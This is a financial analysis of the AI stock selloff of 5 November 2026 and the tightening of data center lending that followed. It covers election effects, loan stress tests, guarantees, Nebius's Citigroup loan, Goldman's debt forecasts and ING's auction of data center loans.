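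Most reports blamed the fall on the election. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, told Reuters that the governorships mattered most because they pointed to a slower data center buildout. Texas was the main worry. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites an estimate that the state accounts for a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned for an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passed new protections.

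Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data center capacity expected to open in 2028.

Few of the limits that investors feared were in force on 5 November.

| Limit on data centers | Who supported it | Status on 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in Texas environmental permits during a review | Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican | Abbott had ordered it |
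| 41 ballot measures on slowing construction | Voters in several places | Most passed |
| Texas moratorium until new laws pass | Hinojosa, a Democrat | Campaign pledge |
| National moratorium | Senator Bernie Sanders | Proposal |

The permit pause makes the simplest political explanation less convincing, because the Republican whom Hinojosa defeated had already restricted data centers. Voters did decide the ballot measures, and Gioino singles out Ohio as a place where they succeeded. A national moratorium was much less likely because, even with both houses of Congress, Democrats would need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

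The effect of Hinojosa's pledge on lenders would depend on how broad the ban was. In July she had called for a ban on new approvals, which might spare campuses already under construction. Completed buildings could become more valuable if no competitor could be built nearby. But it could still hold up a project that needed permits for its own power plant. A broader moratorium could stop work that lenders had already begun to finance, at sites such as the Oracle-linked Frontier campus or Meta's campus in El Paso.

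The laws that end a moratorium might also make construction more expensive. Hinojosa wanted data center companies to hire licensed union workers and stop using nondisclosure agreements. If a borrower's budget is fixed, its lender would have to ask who would pay for such changes.

### Other reasons to sell

AI shares had been falling for a month before anyone knew the election results. The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record 27,599.79 on 6 October, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout*. By the close on election day it had dropped to about 25,370, so about two-thirds of its decline between the record and 5 November came before the results. Some investors may have sold early because they expected Democrats to win, but that is unlikely to explain the whole earlier decline.

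The fall on 5 November was the index's fifth of more than 500 points since mid-October. An earlier one, of 2.6% on 22 October, was described as "the latest shudder for AI stocks" in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100 was already more than 10% below its peak, the usual definition of a correction, on the day before the election.

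High interest rates do more to explain these weeks than the fall on 5 November itself. The US Federal Reserve had raised rates in September, and two of its officials hinted on 5 November that it might do so again. Since market rates climbed in late summer, investors had worried about how CoreWeave and Nebius would fund themselves. But the yield on ten-year government bonds fell to a two-month low of 4.84% that day as investors sought safer assets. If they had been selling shares mainly because they feared higher rates, they would probably have sold long-term bonds too.

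High share prices made a large fall possible, but they don't explain why it happened on 5 November. David Bahnsen, chief investment officer of the investment firm Bahnsen Group, told Kiplinger that technology valuations had become "completely disconnected from reality". He was recommending consumer staples and energy shares instead. The losses among memory chip makers partly support his view. Micron's shares had tripled during the year before falling 17.5%, and Sandisk's had quadrupled before falling 22.3%. Investors with gains that large had good reason to sell at the first serious doubt.

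Qualcomm, a maker of smartphone chips, had also disappointed investors the evening before. The midpoint of its profit forecast for the next quarter was $2.25 a share, while analysts expected $2.27. That may help explain the 9.5% fall in Qualcomm's own shares, but investors can infer very little about the demand for data centers from a two-cent shortfall at a phone chip company.

Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of data center projects from the neoclouds Nebius, IREN and Nscale. Shares in Nebius and IREN both fell by about 15%, and part of their losses may have come from doubts about a major customer.

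### Why the cause is uncertain

Wednesday's trading is the best evidence that the election mattered. Shares in power and cooling suppliers fell by more than 10% as soon as the results were known, on a day when most shares rose. This is what one would expect if investors thought new governors would slow construction.

It is much harder to say how much of Thursday's fall had the same cause. Hyperscalers' shares rose on Wednesday because investors thought construction limits would save the companies money, then fell on Thursday, apparently because investors decided the same limits would hurt them. Ehsan points out that no company had announced anything that would explain such a drop, and no hyperscaler had cut its spending plans. Reporters had to rely on analysts and fund managers, who gave explanations within hours and could not know why millions of other people had sold.

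The pattern of losses has several possible explanations, because chipmakers' shares would fall more than Amazon's whether investors expected fewer permits, tighter credit or less AI spending. Politics would be the more likely explanation if shares in companies that planned to build mainly in Texas had fallen much further than shares in similar companies building elsewhere. The coverage on 5 November contained no such comparison.

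I think the election started the selling in construction-related shares, and existing worries about prices and funding made it spread. Permit problems affect particular sites, so a lender considering a new loan can avoid them by choosing projects that already have their permits, but doubts about whether AI spending will pay off affect every borrower.

### How falling shares affect lending

A lower share price matters to lenders mainly because many borrowers will need more money before their projects can repay what they owe, though it doesn't reduce the rent on a finished data center.

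Some of that money comes from selling new shares. A neocloud with 500 million shares worth $100 each can raise $5 billion by selling 50 million new ones, which leaves its existing owners with 91% of the company. If the price halves, it must sell 100 million, and they keep only 83%. CoreWeave and Nebius shares had each lost at least half their value since 6 October. If owners refuse to sell new shares at the lower price, the company can build less or borrow more, and more borrowing leaves lenders with less equity to absorb losses before they do.

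Strong companies could still sell shares. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and were well received, even though the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026).

Replacing a construction loan with bonds also becomes less certain. In the example of the 200-megawatt campus, lenders provided $1.95 billion, or 75% of the cost of the building and its power supply. If nervous bond investors will lend only 65%, or $1.69 billion, the owner has to find another $260 million to repay the bank, perhaps by selling shares when they are cheap. The same doubts can affect both the share and bond markets, though a fall in shares doesn't force bond investors to lend less. On 5 November the yearly cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record of almost 13% of the amount insured.

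Delay can hurt a lender even if share prices recover. If a nearly finished building stands idle for a year for lack of a permit, interest at 7.5% on a fully drawn loan of $1.95 billion comes to $146 million, or 22% of the owner's $650 million investment. A delay early in construction costs less because the borrower has not yet drawn the whole loan.

Lenders at Abilene have more reason to worry about a construction pause than Hyperion's bondholders do, because Oracle's rent starts only on delivery, while Meta has promised to pay rent during delays. But Meta's promise might not cover a pause ordered by a government, which could count as force majeure.

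Funding problems also contributed to the fall in shares. The Straits Times reported that investors feared a reckoning for smaller companies that already had trouble raising money. The fall in these companies' shares made raising money harder still, so some of the fears could be partly self-fulfilling.

### No lasting recovery by 4 December

The Nasdaq Composite regained 58% of its 5 November loss by 13 November, then fell well below its 5 November level. The table compares later closes with those of 5 November. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026) gives the 5 November closes as 24,315 for the Nasdaq Composite and 7,353.73 for the S&P 500.

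| Close | Nasdaq Composite | Change since 5 November | S&P 500 | Change since 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | 25,136 | +3.4% | 7,562 | +2.8% |
| 20 November | 22,618 | −7.0% | 6,910 | −6.0% |
| 27 November | 24,130 | −0.8% | 7,298 | −0.8% |
| 1 December | 24,800 | +2.0% | 7,404 | +0.7% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | −0.5% | 7,297 | −0.8% |

The levels for 13 and 20 November are calculated from the weekly changes in ABC News' report and in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). They imply that the Nasdaq Composite lost about 5.3% on 20 November alone, nearly as much as on 5 November, in a week with no election. News about Nvidia's leadership complicates the comparison, since AI shares rallied the following Monday when the company unexpectedly reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive.

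That rally began Wall Street's strongest week in more than a year, according to *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (Troise, 2026). *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite were still on track for their worst November since 2008. By 1 December the Nasdaq Composite had regained about a third of its 5 November loss.

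It lost all of that again by the end of the week. On 4 December the index fell 2.4%, and CoreWeave fell about 12%, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia had problems of its own that day, including a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its quarterly accounts.

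Share prices on 4 December were close to where they had been after the 5 November fall, but borrowing had become more expensive. The ten-year government yield had risen from 4.84% to 5.02%, and traders saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates again the following week.

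## What lenders began to check and refuse, November 2026

Reuters reported that by 9 November, the Monday after the fall, banks and credit investors were examining AI loans more closely and hesitating to make new ones. Some claims in this account are better supported than others.

| What Reuters reported | Basis |
|---|---|
| Some banks were reluctant to fund more AI deals, even guaranteed ones | Several unnamed people in banking and credit |
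| The change came within a few days and affected deals backed by Anthropic and Google | Two unnamed people, who did not name the lenders |
| Lenders were stress-testing cash flows and rereading contracts | Two unnamed people |
| Nebius dropped a planned bond in October | One unnamed person |
| Debt investors' books were full | Chris Poggi, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray |
| Most lenders would wait and see | Jay Bala, head of the investment firm AIP |
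| The Singapore bank OCBC was making sure that its deals had enough cash flow | Tan Teck Long, its chief executive |
| Spreads on hyperscalers' ten-year debt had widened by about 50 basis points in 2026 | Yuri Seliger, an analyst at Bank of America |
| JPMorgan had $29 billion of loans in a property category that includes data centers | Figures for the end of September |

The two claims that matter most to borrowers are that lenders were hesitating over guaranteed loans and that they began doing so within days. Both depend on Reuters' anonymous sources. Bankers have ordinary reasons to stay anonymous, since they could lose a client by discussing its loans. But some people in this market would profit if nervous banks sold their loans cheaply. Anthropic and Google declined to comment.

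The named people made narrower claims. Poggi said investors were deciding whether they had already lent all they would "this year". If he meant yearly budgets, some of them could start lending again in January. Bala's firm manages only $300 million, and he was predicting what larger lenders would do. Tan was describing how OCBC structures its deals, and it may always have structured them that way.

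Banks earn fees for arranging loans, bond sales and share sales for AI companies. They give up that income when they refuse a deal, so their reluctance is more convincing than a complaint from an investor who wants a higher interest rate.

### The retreat began in October

Other reports support the claim that lenders were pulling back, but they date the pullback earlier. Mills's *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (2026), published by Axios on 16 October, reported that financiers had begun to say openly that the spending might not pay off. On 29 October, 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) reported that yields on some AI bonds and loans had reached double digits and that bankers were finding it harder to pass the risk to insurers and other investors. Nebius also dropped its bond in October. Lenders were therefore already cautious before shares fell on 5 November,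 though the fall may have led some banks to refuse to lend.

The October reports also contain evidence that credit was still available. The trading firm Citadel Securities, which 金融界 cites for its warnings, was worried about later years, when companies would need trillions of dollars more and asset managers might not want to buy that much debt. It was not predicting an imminent credit crunch, and the largest technology companies had raised tens of billions of dollars that same week.

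Central banks' surveys of lenders do little to show how lenders reacted to the fall. Derby (2026), in *Fed lending officer survey finds stable standard*, reported that American banks had left their standards for business loans "basically unchanged" in roughly the second quarter. Those standards were on the easier side of their range since 2005. The Federal Reserve released its next survey on 2 November, three days before the fall, according to Newsroom America's *Federal Reserve Releases Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* (2026). The banks had therefore answered too early to report any reaction.

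Euro area banks did become stricter. The share that tightened standards for business loans in the third quarter exceeded the share that eased them by 9 percentage points, compared with the 5 points banks had expected, according to EconoTimes' *Euro area banks tighten business lending standards beyond expectations* (2026). But these surveys cover all business loans, so a bank could stop lending to data center developers and still truthfully report that its overall standards had not changed.

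A Goldman Sachs research note of 17 November is the best evidence from after the fall to support Reuters' account. Goldman acknowledged that stricter terms had slowed AI project finance during the quarter and that unfinished deals were piling up, according to 东方财富网's *高盛上调2027年AI项目融资预期逾八成至5450亿美元 并提示融资成本走高* (2026). Goldman earns money by arranging this kind of debt, so it had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty. But the quarter began on 1 October, so the note also can't show how much of the slowdown came after 5 November.

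### A stress test on one loan

In a stress test, a lender calculates whether a borrower could keep paying if business went badly. Reuters' sources said lenders were running these tests for economic downturns but gave no figures, so the numbers in this example are assumed.

A developer borrows $2.08 billion at 7% to build the 200-megawatt campus that Van Nieuwerburgh priced. The loan covers 80% of the $2.6 billion cost of the building and its power supply, which is at the top of the usual range. The developer pays only interest, $145.6 million a year, and owes the whole principal at the end. The lender requires a coverage ratio of 1.3, so the project must generate $189.3 million of cash a year after running costs.

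| Assumed case | Cash per year | Payments per year | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $189.3 million | $145.6 million | 1.30 |
| Cash falls by 23% | $145.7 million | $145.6 million | 1.00 |
| Interest rate rises to 8.5% | $189.3 million | $176.8 million | 1.07 |
| Cash falls by 10% and the rate rises to 8.5% | $170.4 million | $176.8 million | 0.96 |
| Developer repays the loan in equal installments over 20 years, at 7% | $189.3 million | $196.3 million | 0.96 |

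A 23% fall in cash would use up the whole cushion. If the interest rate rose to 8.5%, a fall in cash of less than 7% would be enough to leave the project short.

A rate of 8.5% was plausible in November 2026, when buyers of the bonds for Oracle's Michigan campus could already get almost 9%. A project with long-term fixed-rate bonds is protected from a rise in rates until those bonds mature. A project with a construction loan usually pays a rate that moves with the market, and it is exposed to higher rates again when it refinances.

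The last line of the table shows that a project with a coverage ratio of 1.3, which a lender might consider safe, could not afford to repay its loan over 20 years, even if nothing went wrong. The lender would get its principal back only if the developer refinanced the loan or sold the building, or if the rent rose. So two projects with the same coverage ratio can carry very different risks, depending on whether their payments include principal.

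If the developer received no rent for six months, it would still have to pay about $73 million in interest, as well as insurance, property taxes and upkeep. In a normal year the project has only $43.7 million left after paying interest, so saving $73 million would take 20 months. A lender can require the developer to set the money aside at the start, but the developer then has to raise more cash before the project earns anything.

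A tenant with a fixed lease owes the same rent in a recession, so the test is more realistic for a neocloud that has to sell some of its computing at market prices. For a building with one tenant, the main dangers are that the rent starts late, that it stops for a time, or that the tenant uses a right to leave, and most of these depend on the contracts.

### What the contracts allow

Reuters' sources said lenders were checking the contracts' service obligations, operational deadlines, and the conditions under which a large customer could reduce or end its commitment.

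A service obligation is a standard that the data center must meet. The owner of a building may promise uninterrupted power and enough cooling, and a neocloud may promise that an agreed number of chips will be working at any time. If the promise is broken, the customer may be able to pay less or, after repeated failures, end the contract. In the example, if outages cost the developer a tenth of its yearly cash, the ratio would fall from 1.3 to 1.17. Lenders can limit this risk by choosing experienced operators and insisting on the right to replace a failing operator before the customer can leave.

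A contract may let the customer cancel if the data center is not ready by a certain date, so the lender compares that date with the construction schedule and asks what could delay the work. The lender can tolerate a delay that only adds interest, but a cancellation would leave it with an unfinished building and no tenant.

The elections had made such delays more plausible. Goldman's economists thought local pauses on construction could affect about 45% of planned American data center capacity, though they expected the pauses to be short. A four-month pause might do no lasting harm to a project with a year to spare before its deadline, but a project on a tighter schedule could lose its only customer.

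A customer's right to reduce its commitment can be as dangerous as a right to cancel. If the customer in the example could give up a quarter of the building and the developer's cash fell in proportion, the ratio would fall to 0.98. Lenders therefore compare the interest with the smallest amount the customer must pay under any circumstances.

Lenders also check what the customer would owe if it left. Suppose it had to pay the developer one year's cash, or $189 million. That would cover nearly 16 months of interest, which might be long enough to find a new tenant. But it is only 9% of the principal, so without a new tenant, the lender would depend on selling the building.

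These checks are ordinary in project finance, and a careful lender would have made them in 2025 too. But lenders were competing for deals that year, and some apparently relied on a famous name instead of reading the contracts closely. Lenders that now do so might still make many of the same loans, but they would demand more cash from the owner, a longer notice period or a later deadline.

### Why a guarantee from Google might not be enough

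Alphabet earned more than $40 billion in operating income in the third quarter of 2026, so lenders had little reason to fear that Google would be unable to pay. Some hesitated anyway, and Reuters' sources did not explain why. The most likely reason is the one Poggi gave, that lenders already held too much of this debt.

A guarantee can make that problem worse. A bank that relies on Google's guarantee has to count the loan toward the amount it is willing to risk on Google. If it lends $2.08 billion to each of three unrelated developers and Google guarantees all three loans, its exposure to Google is $6.24 billion. If its limit for Google were $6 billion, it would have to refuse the third loan or make a smaller one, however safe it thought Google was.

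JPMorgan's figures give some idea of how quickly a bank's exposure to data centers can grow. At the end of September, the bank had $29 billion of loans on "other income-producing properties", a category that includes data centers and other properties. This was 12% of its commercial real estate loans (implying a total of about $240 billion), up from 8% three years earlier. Only apartment buildings accounted for a larger share.

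The data center share of the $29 billion is unknown, so the growth may have come partly from other buildings. The category is also a poor measure of JPMorgan's total AI lending because it covers property loans, not loans to hyperscalers or to companies that lease out chips. JPMorgan declined to comment.

A guarantee may also fail to cover what goes wrong. Google's guarantee of Anthropic's rent at Hubbard was to start only once the building was finished. Even then, a promise to pay a tenant's rent generally covers only rent that the tenant owes. If the power fails and the contract lets Anthropic stop paying, Google may owe nothing either. Lenders therefore have to check service obligations and deadlines even when the guarantor is as rich as Google.

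Google's guarantee would protect whoever held a loan until it matured, but not a bank that had to sell the loan at a discount because buyers had begun to demand a wider spread.

Anthropic's guarantee is weaker than Google's because an AI slump could hurt both Anthropic and the borrower. Reuters' sources mentioned Google and Anthropic together, so it is impossible to tell whether lenders were refusing Google's guarantee as often as Anthropic's.

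### Lenders want more from Nvidia

In deals that relied on a chipmaker's guarantee, the argument was about its size, 东方财富网 reported.

In August 2026 Nvidia launched a $500 billion program with Goldman and other institutions to finance chips, offering to guarantee up to 25% of each deal. Three months later the program had not completed any deals. Lenders wanted Nvidia to guarantee a larger share and pointed to Broadcom, which had guaranteed $30 billion (about 86%) of the $35 billion borrowed to buy chips for Anthropic.

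The difference between Nvidia's and Broadcom's backing matters most when used chips are nearly worthless. Suppose lenders provide $10 billion, the customer immediately stops paying and the chips sell for $4 billion. If Nvidia's 25% covered the first losses, Nvidia would pay $2.5 billion and the lenders would lose $3.5 billion. With a guarantee like Broadcom's, the senior lenders would get everything back and the junior lenders would lose their roughly $1.4 billion.

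Nvidia was becoming more careful too. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company would strictly assess any new investments, commitments and guarantees, though it would still support some very strong customers. Kress put Nvidia's existing guarantees at about $118 billion. If borrowers used the whole $500 billion program, Nvidia could owe up to $125 billion more, even at the 25% share that lenders had found too small.

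Rating agencies had also noticed the growing number of commitments. S&P lowered its outlooks for Broadcom and Meta in late October, partly because of their off-balance-sheet commitments, according to 华尔街见闻's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), a Chinese report on two Goldman notes. Each new guarantee protects one group of lenders but slightly weakens the company that the other lenders also rely on for protection.

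### Nebius drops a bond and borrows for 364 days

Reuters reported that the retreat was strongest among neoclouds and independent data center developers. CoreWeave's shares had fallen 35% since the start of the year, and its bonds had also dropped sharply. The brokerage Baird said construction delays or moratoriums could hurt companies including CoreWeave and Oracle.

CoreWeave's bonds were already falling in mid-October, and the drop led investors to sell shares in other AI infrastructure companies, according to Reuters' *Nebius gets $3.5 billion Citi facility for data center growth* (2026). The timing was bad for Nebius, a rival that was considering a bond sale, because investors can compare its new bonds with CoreWeave's existing ones. If CoreWeave's bonds get cheaper, Nebius has to offer a higher yield to compete.

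Nebius had been exploring a sale of high-yield (junk) bonds in September. An unnamed person told Reuters that Nebius gave up the idea in October. The person did not give a reason, and Nebius did not respond. Nebius may have found no buyers at a price it would accept, or it may have preferred the loan it got from Citigroup that month.

Citigroup agreed to lend Nebius up to $3.5 billion for data centers, GPUs and general purposes. The 364-day loan is secured on assets. Its interest rate starts at 2.75 percentage points above a benchmark and rises to at most 3.5 points above it, according to Dow Jones' *Nebius Shares Down on $3.5 Billion Loan for Data Centers, GPUs* (2026). If Nebius borrows the full amount, that margin will cost it about $96 million a year at the starting rate and about $123 million at the maximum.

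Citigroup's loan to Nebius was not expensive for a young company in a nervous market. The banks that financed Oracle's Texas and Wisconsin campuses had charged 2.5 points. Citigroup's main protection is the loan's short term. Data centers and chips take years to earn back their cost, so by October 2027 Nebius will almost certainly have to replace the loan, extend it or raise the money elsewhere. If Nebius had sold bonds instead, it would have had longer to repay.

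Nebius' shares fell 7.3% on the day it announced the loan, but the Nasdaq Composite also fell 2.6% that day, so the drop is weak evidence of what shareholders thought of the loan. Nebius' shares were still up 90% for the year, while CoreWeave's were heading for a large loss.

Customers also help fund Nebius's capital spending by paying early. About 70% of its deals in the second quarter included prepayments that covered 50% to 60% of the related spending, according to EconoTimes' *Nebius Secures Access to $3.5 Billion Citi Financing Facility* (2026). On such a deal, Nebius would need to raise only $400 million to $500 million elsewhere for $1 billion of equipment. A neocloud whose customers prepay can keep growing after lenders become cautious, but it depends even more on a few large customers.

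Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October that demand for AI clouds' services was enormous but that a shortage of capital was holding them back, as 智通财经's *Nebius(NBIS.US)获花旗35亿美元贷款 黄仁勋口中的AI云扩产“钱荒”迎来转机* (2026) reported. Huang stood to gain from more lending to AI clouds, which spend much of what they borrow on Nvidia's chips. But his statement fits Nebius, which could borrow billions of dollars that month, though only for a year.

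### Hyperscalers pay a little more

The richest companies could still borrow in early November. The five hyperscalers sold $67 billion of bonds in about a week, 华尔街见闻 reported. That total included more than $25 billion from Microsoft, its first dollar bonds since 2017.

Seliger's figures measure how this borrowing had affected prices. If the 20-point rise in industrial companies' spreads reflects conditions that affected every strong borrower, about 30 points of the hyperscalers' 50-point rise were specific to them. On $25 billion of bonds, 30 basis points cost $75 million a year, too little to change the plans of a company that spends $25 billion every few months.

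A new bond usually has to yield slightly more than the same company's existing bonds, a difference called the new-issue concession. Goldman put this at about 18 basis points for AI deals in the first days of November, just before the market fell, compared with an average of about 8 since the start of 2025. Borrowers outside AI paid less than 7. Hyperscalers may have had to pay more because they were selling so many bonds at once.

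Spreads had been widening outside AI too. By 4 November the average spread on dollar investment-grade bonds was 89 basis points, close to its March high of 93, and the average on junk bonds was 324, close to its high of 335. Goldman expected both to pass those highs within weeks. Over ten months, investors had earned only 0.1 percentage points more on investment-grade bonds than on government bonds, which was almost nothing for the extra risk.

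These prices are better evidence than unnamed sources, but they show only that investors wanted higher returns for lending to AI companies over the course of 2026. They don't confirm that banks changed their minds after 5 November, since Goldman's figures stop the day before and Seliger's cover the whole year. Bond prices also don't show which loans banks refused to make.

### Goldman keeps raising its forecasts

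Lenders in November were also thinking about how much debt would come next. Reuters quoted Goldman's forecast that hyperscalers would issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, more than 60% above its $250 billion estimate for 2026, but both numbers were already out of date.

| Date | Hyperscaler debt in 2026 | Hyperscaler debt in 2027 | AI project finance in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | $250 billion forecast | about $400 billion | – |
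| October | – | $420 billion | $300 billion |
| Early November | $296 billion already issued | $440 billion | about $300 billion |
| 17 November | – | – | $545 billion |

The July forecast comes from 中财网's *高盛预测2027年科技巨头AI投资35%靠债务* (2026) and the October one from 华尔街见闻's *高盛：AI不缺钱，私募市场还有4.5万亿美元弹药*. $440 billion would be 49% more than the $296 billion that hyperscalers had already issued. That growth is lower than Reuters reported only because the companies borrowed much more in 2026 than Goldman had expected.

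Goldman attributed the surge to the five companies' combined negative free cash flow in the third quarter and to some of them raising money early for 2027 because they could not be sure of getting it later. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) had predicted in August that free operating cash flow would be negative in both 2026 and 2027 at the six largest hyperscalers, one more company than Goldman counts.

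They also could not easily stop spending, because they had promised to buy $1.9 trillion of electricity, servers, outside computing and other items, not counting leases. Of that, $685 billion was due by the end of 2027.

Early borrowing moves some of next year's debt into this year, so borrowing in 2027 could be lower than forecast. But it also gives investors a reason to wait. Suppose an investor expects the spread on a ten-year bond to widen by 20 basis points over the next month. If that happened, buying now would lose about 1.5%, while waiting a month would mean giving up only about 0.1% in extra interest. If enough investors wait, their waiting widens the spread.

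Hyperscalers and chipmakers were due to repay investors only about $45 billion of debt in 2027 and 2028 combined, according to Jeffrey Papai, a Goldman credit trader quoted by 卜 (2026) in *高盛警告*. Even if all of it came due in 2027, investors would need almost $400 billion more, mostly from new savings or the sale of other bonds, to buy the $440 billion of debt that Goldman expected hyperscalers alone to issue.

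In September, Papai roughly estimated that hyperscalers and chipmakers together would borrow $340 billion in 2027. Papai expected only one more large hyperscaler bond in the last quarter of 2026, but the companies then completed five in about a week. Goldman's July forecast was also too low. These misses suggest that it is easy to underestimate how much the companies want to borrow, but such forecasts do not show that investors will lend that much.

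In October Goldman thought the bond and loan markets would remain open to AI borrowers into 2027 and 2028, and counted $4.5 trillion of uninvested money in private funds. It expected more argument about the price of risk than about whether money was available. But much of that money is probably not meant for loans, since private funds also buy companies and property. A better guide to what these funds will lend is the roughly $225 billion of data center financing that private markets had completed since the start of 2025, excluding deals secured on chips.

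On 17 November Goldman raised its forecast for project finance by more than 80%, to $545 billion, with $225 billion for data center buildings and $320 billion for chips. Borrowers had raised about $150 billion of AI project finance so far in 2026, including only $48 billion for chips. Goldman was therefore forecasting that chip lending would grow almost sevenfold in a year, while no deal had yet closed under Nvidia's program.

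In its new forecast, Goldman reasoned that investors in ordinary corporate bonds could absorb only so much debt from highly rated companies and were becoming choosier about weaker ones. More of the spending would therefore have to go through special-purpose companies, which pay higher spreads and repay their debt from a project's contracts. But lenders were pulling back and had started to question those contracts, so the $545 billion is better read as an estimate of how much borrowers will seek than of how much they will get.

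If Goldman left its other forecast at $440 billion, it now expected hyperscalers and AI projects to seek almost $1 trillion in 2027. It advised investors to be patient and selective, because spreads on data center debt were more likely to widen than to narrow much. Higher interest rates meant that developers would have to charge tenants more rent. If tenants refused to pay it, the projects would have to borrow less and their owners would have to put in more of their own money.

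## Loan sales and stalled deals, 6 November to early December 2026

On 5 November 2026, the day technology shares fell, Bloomberg reported that an unidentified seller was auctioning 12 data center loans with a combined face value of about $500 million. According to Ehsan (2026), in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*, people familiar with the sale soon identified the seller as the Dutch bank ING, which has not confirmed it.

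### How ING's auction worked

Banks usually sell loans quietly and one at a time. ING instead used a process that traders call "bids wanted in competition", in which the seller sends investors a list of loans and a deadline, and each investor submits a sealed price for the loans it wants. If three funds bid 93, 91 and 88 cents on the dollar for a $25 million loan, the seller could accept $23.25 million from the highest bidder and lose $1.75 million, or turn down all three and keep the loan.

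An auction is quick, but everyone who receives the list learns that the bank wants to sell. A fund that expects few rivals may bid well below what it thinks a loan is worth. A low winning bid can therefore result from a lack of bidders, even if the borrower is sound.

ING's auction was one of the first to consist entirely of data center debt, according to 中财网's *中期选举后“黑天鹅”真要飞？* (2026). The minimum bid was $10 million. The borrowers included the data center operators CyrusOne, EdgeConnex and Vantage Data Centers. Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus that Oracle had leased to supply OpenAI, accounted for $25 million of the debt, or 5%.

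Bids were due on 19 November. The seller in such an auction does not have to publish or accept any bids. The day before the deadline, Sing Tao Daily's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Financial Times report, gave the prices that people close to the market expected. It also reported that the French bank Société Générale was trying to sell about $300 million of debt from two other Oracle campuses, Lighthouse in Wisconsin and Frontier in Texas.

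| Debt on Oracle-leased campuses | Cents on the dollar | When | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter loan | 89 to 91 | September | Banks' private quotes |
| Jupiter loan | about 85 | 18 November | Expected sale price |
| Lighthouse and Frontier loans | above 90 | 18 November | Quotes |
| Michigan bonds | about 88 | Late October | Recorded trades |

All the November prices come from unnamed people, and none is the price of a completed sale. The two banks offered only $325 million of Jupiter, Lighthouse and Frontier debt, or 0.6% of the $56 billion that banks had lent to the three projects.

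Even at 90 cents on the dollar, selling the Wisconsin and Texas loans would cost Société Générale as much as their margin over the entire four-year term. The loans charge 2.5 percentage points a year over a benchmark rate.

### Why Jupiter was cheaper

On 10 September Oracle told investors that the New Mexico campus was "definitely on track". By early November the project was behind schedule because it still lacked power permits, and Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice, blaming an event outside its control.

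A force majeure notice can excuse or postpone some of a company's duties, but it does not cancel a lease. Jupiter's lenders care most about the duty to pay rent. If the developer had drawn all $18 billion at an interest rate of 7%, each month without rent would add $105 million of interest. Lenders would fare worst if the lease let Oracle leave after a long enough delay.

All three loans depend on Oracle and OpenAI, so worries about either company should lower their prices by similar amounts. The gap of at least 5 cents between the Jupiter loan and the other two is therefore probably due to Jupiter's site, unless the Jupiter loan has worse terms.

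The price of Jupiter's loan had also fallen by about 5 cents since September. The permit delay is one likely reason, but interest rates had risen and Oracle's credit had become more expensive to insure, so the delay may not explain the whole drop.

Oracle could still raise money in its own name. Ehsan reported that the company sold $20 billion of shares and notes on 3 November. But in its latest quarter it spent $28.5 billion on capital investment and had negative free cash flow of $5.4 billion. Its managers said capital "does not all have to flow from Oracle's side", meaning suppliers and partners would provide some of it. If those partners have to pay more to borrow, Oracle will probably pay more rent.

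### What a buyer earns at 85 cents

Suppose a loan has four years left, pays 7% interest once a year and repays all its principal at the end. A buyer who pays $85 for each $100 of debt receives $7 a year and then the full $100. The buyer's yearly return *y* is the rate that makes those payments worth $85 today:

85 = 7/(1 + *y*) + 7/(1 + *y*)² + 7/(1 + *y*)³ + 107/(1 + *y*)⁴

A buyer who paid $85 would earn about 11.9% a year, with 8.2 percentage points coming from interest and the rest from the $15 gain when the loan is repaid. Jupiter's loan probably had only about three years left, but an extension would make a buyer wait longer for that gain.

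| Price paid | Repaid after 3 years | Repaid after 4 years | Repaid after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 cents | 9.0% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| 90 cents | 11.1% | 10.2% | 9.6% |
| 85 cents | 13.4% | 11.9% | 11.1% |

These returns depend on full repayment, but a buyer who pays 85 cents on the dollar has some protection if the project does worse than expected. In the four-year example, the buyer would still earn 7% a year if the borrower paid all the interest but repaid only about 80 cents of each dollar of principal.

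The Jupiter price of 85 is also consistent with most buyers taking the risk of failure seriously but still expecting full repayment, rather than a 15% loss of principal. Suppose buyers would pay 90 cents on the dollar for a similar loan on a site without permit problems, and that if Jupiter's permits never came, lenders would get their interest but only 60% of their principal. If that outcome became about 18 percentage points more likely, the price would fall from 90 to 85. If buyers expected to recover less, a smaller increase would be enough.

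### Why the banks were selling

Unnamed people told the Financial Times that the sales had been going on for months and were mainly portfolio management, not a rush to get rid of deteriorating loans. After the Democrats' victory raised the prospect of stricter rules for data centers, banks hurried to tidy up their balance sheets before the end of the year. Reviews of data center lending by the Bank of England and the European Central Bank added to the pressure.

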